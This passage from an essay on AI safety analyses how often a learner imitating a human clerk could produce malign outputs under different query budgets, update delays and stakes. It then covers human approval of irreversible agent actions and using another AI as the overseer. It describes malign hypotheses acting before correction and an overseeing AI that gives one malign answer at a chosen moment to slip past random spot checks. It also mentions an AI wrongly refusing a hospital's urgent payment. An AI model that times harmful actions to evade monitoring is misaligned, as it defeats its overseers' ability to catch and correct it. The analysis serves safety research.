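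The mixture that makes no human queries does even better in this setting. At a gap of 100 bits it produces at most about 69 malign outputs, which would cost the office £6,900. An office that could bear a loss of £1 million might struggle to pay for the queries at a gap of 22 bits, but it could afford 10,000 malign outputs from this mixture, which allows a gap of about 14,400 bits.

However, the figure of 69 holds only if the learner updates its weights before the next request. If the learner waits for the evening's marks, a dominant malign hypothesis can refuse all 1,000 of the day's payments before losing any weight. Updating once every k requests multiplies the limit by up to k, so daily updates could raise it to about 69,000 malign outputs, or £6.9 million. The delay before correction matters as much here as in Christiano's formula.

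### When one error is final

If one malign output could end the business or do something worse, 69 is too many, even without a margin of safety. To keep the mixture's expected number of malign outputs below 0.01, the malign mass has to be less than about a hundredth of the benign weight, which is a gap of −6.6 bits. To keep it below one in a million, the gap has to be −20 bits. If the gap is positive, we can't be very confident that a learner that never queries a human will avoid a malign output.

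Many real dangers fall between these cases. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of research notes, describes a catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. At a gap of 100 bits, the expected 69 malign outputs would be too few to supply them all. The actual number varies by chance, but for a perfectly predictable clerk, a standard estimate puts the probability of reaching 100 below 0.3%. The expected number can reach 100 once the gap is about 145 bits.

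That is too reassuring, because the clerk's normal work may already supply 60 of the preconditions, leaving the malign hypotheses to supply only 40. Christiano also warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could deteriorate in a thousand small pieces that people don't understand. If the clerk can't tell that a decision was wrong, the evening's marks won't count against the hypothesis that caused it, and the limit of 69 no longer applies.

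A designer could use the mixture for reversible actions and ask a person about irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by AI agents, such as running code or sending a message, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 human answers a day would cover every irreversible action in a system that takes 1.25 million actions a day, whatever the malign ratio. A system that takes 2.5 billion actions a day would need 20 million answers.

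The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which classified the actions one at a time. Anthropic says it couldn't see how individual actions combined into longer sequences, and a series of reversible steps can still have an irreversible result. In the fraud that involved changing a supplier's bank details, skipping a call and releasing a payment, only the payment was clearly irreversible, and the warning signs were in the two steps before it.

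People also have to keep paying attention. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching. Interrupting works well when a mistake takes time to do damage, but it doesn't help when a single step does the damage.

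### An AI in the clerk's place

The company could afford more answers by having another AI give them. If each answer cost a thousandth as much as a person's, the same budget would cover 10 more bits, enough to handle a gap of 32 bits at the linear rate. At a millionth, it would cover 20 more, enough for 42 bits. To reach 100 bits, each answer would have to be about 3 × 10^23 times cheaper than a person's.

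Having an AI answer the queries in place of the clerk also changes what the theorems guarantee. The learner will behave like whoever answers its queries, so the benign hypothesis is now the true model of the answering AI. If that AI would refuse the hospital's urgent payment, a learner that also refuses has imitated it perfectly. When the AI gives that refusal as an answer, the learner keeps the hypotheses that were wrong about the clerk and eliminates the ones that correctly predicted the clerk's decision.

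So the answering AI has to be reliable in the cases where the learner isn't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that several safeguards protect better than one only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make these systems' outputs more correlated than those of different people. It also argues that training pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

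With 10,000 human checks a day, the company could review a random one in every thousand of 10 million daily AI answers. That would soon expose an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. But if an AI gave only one malign answer, at a moment it chose, the checks would miss it 99.9% of the time.
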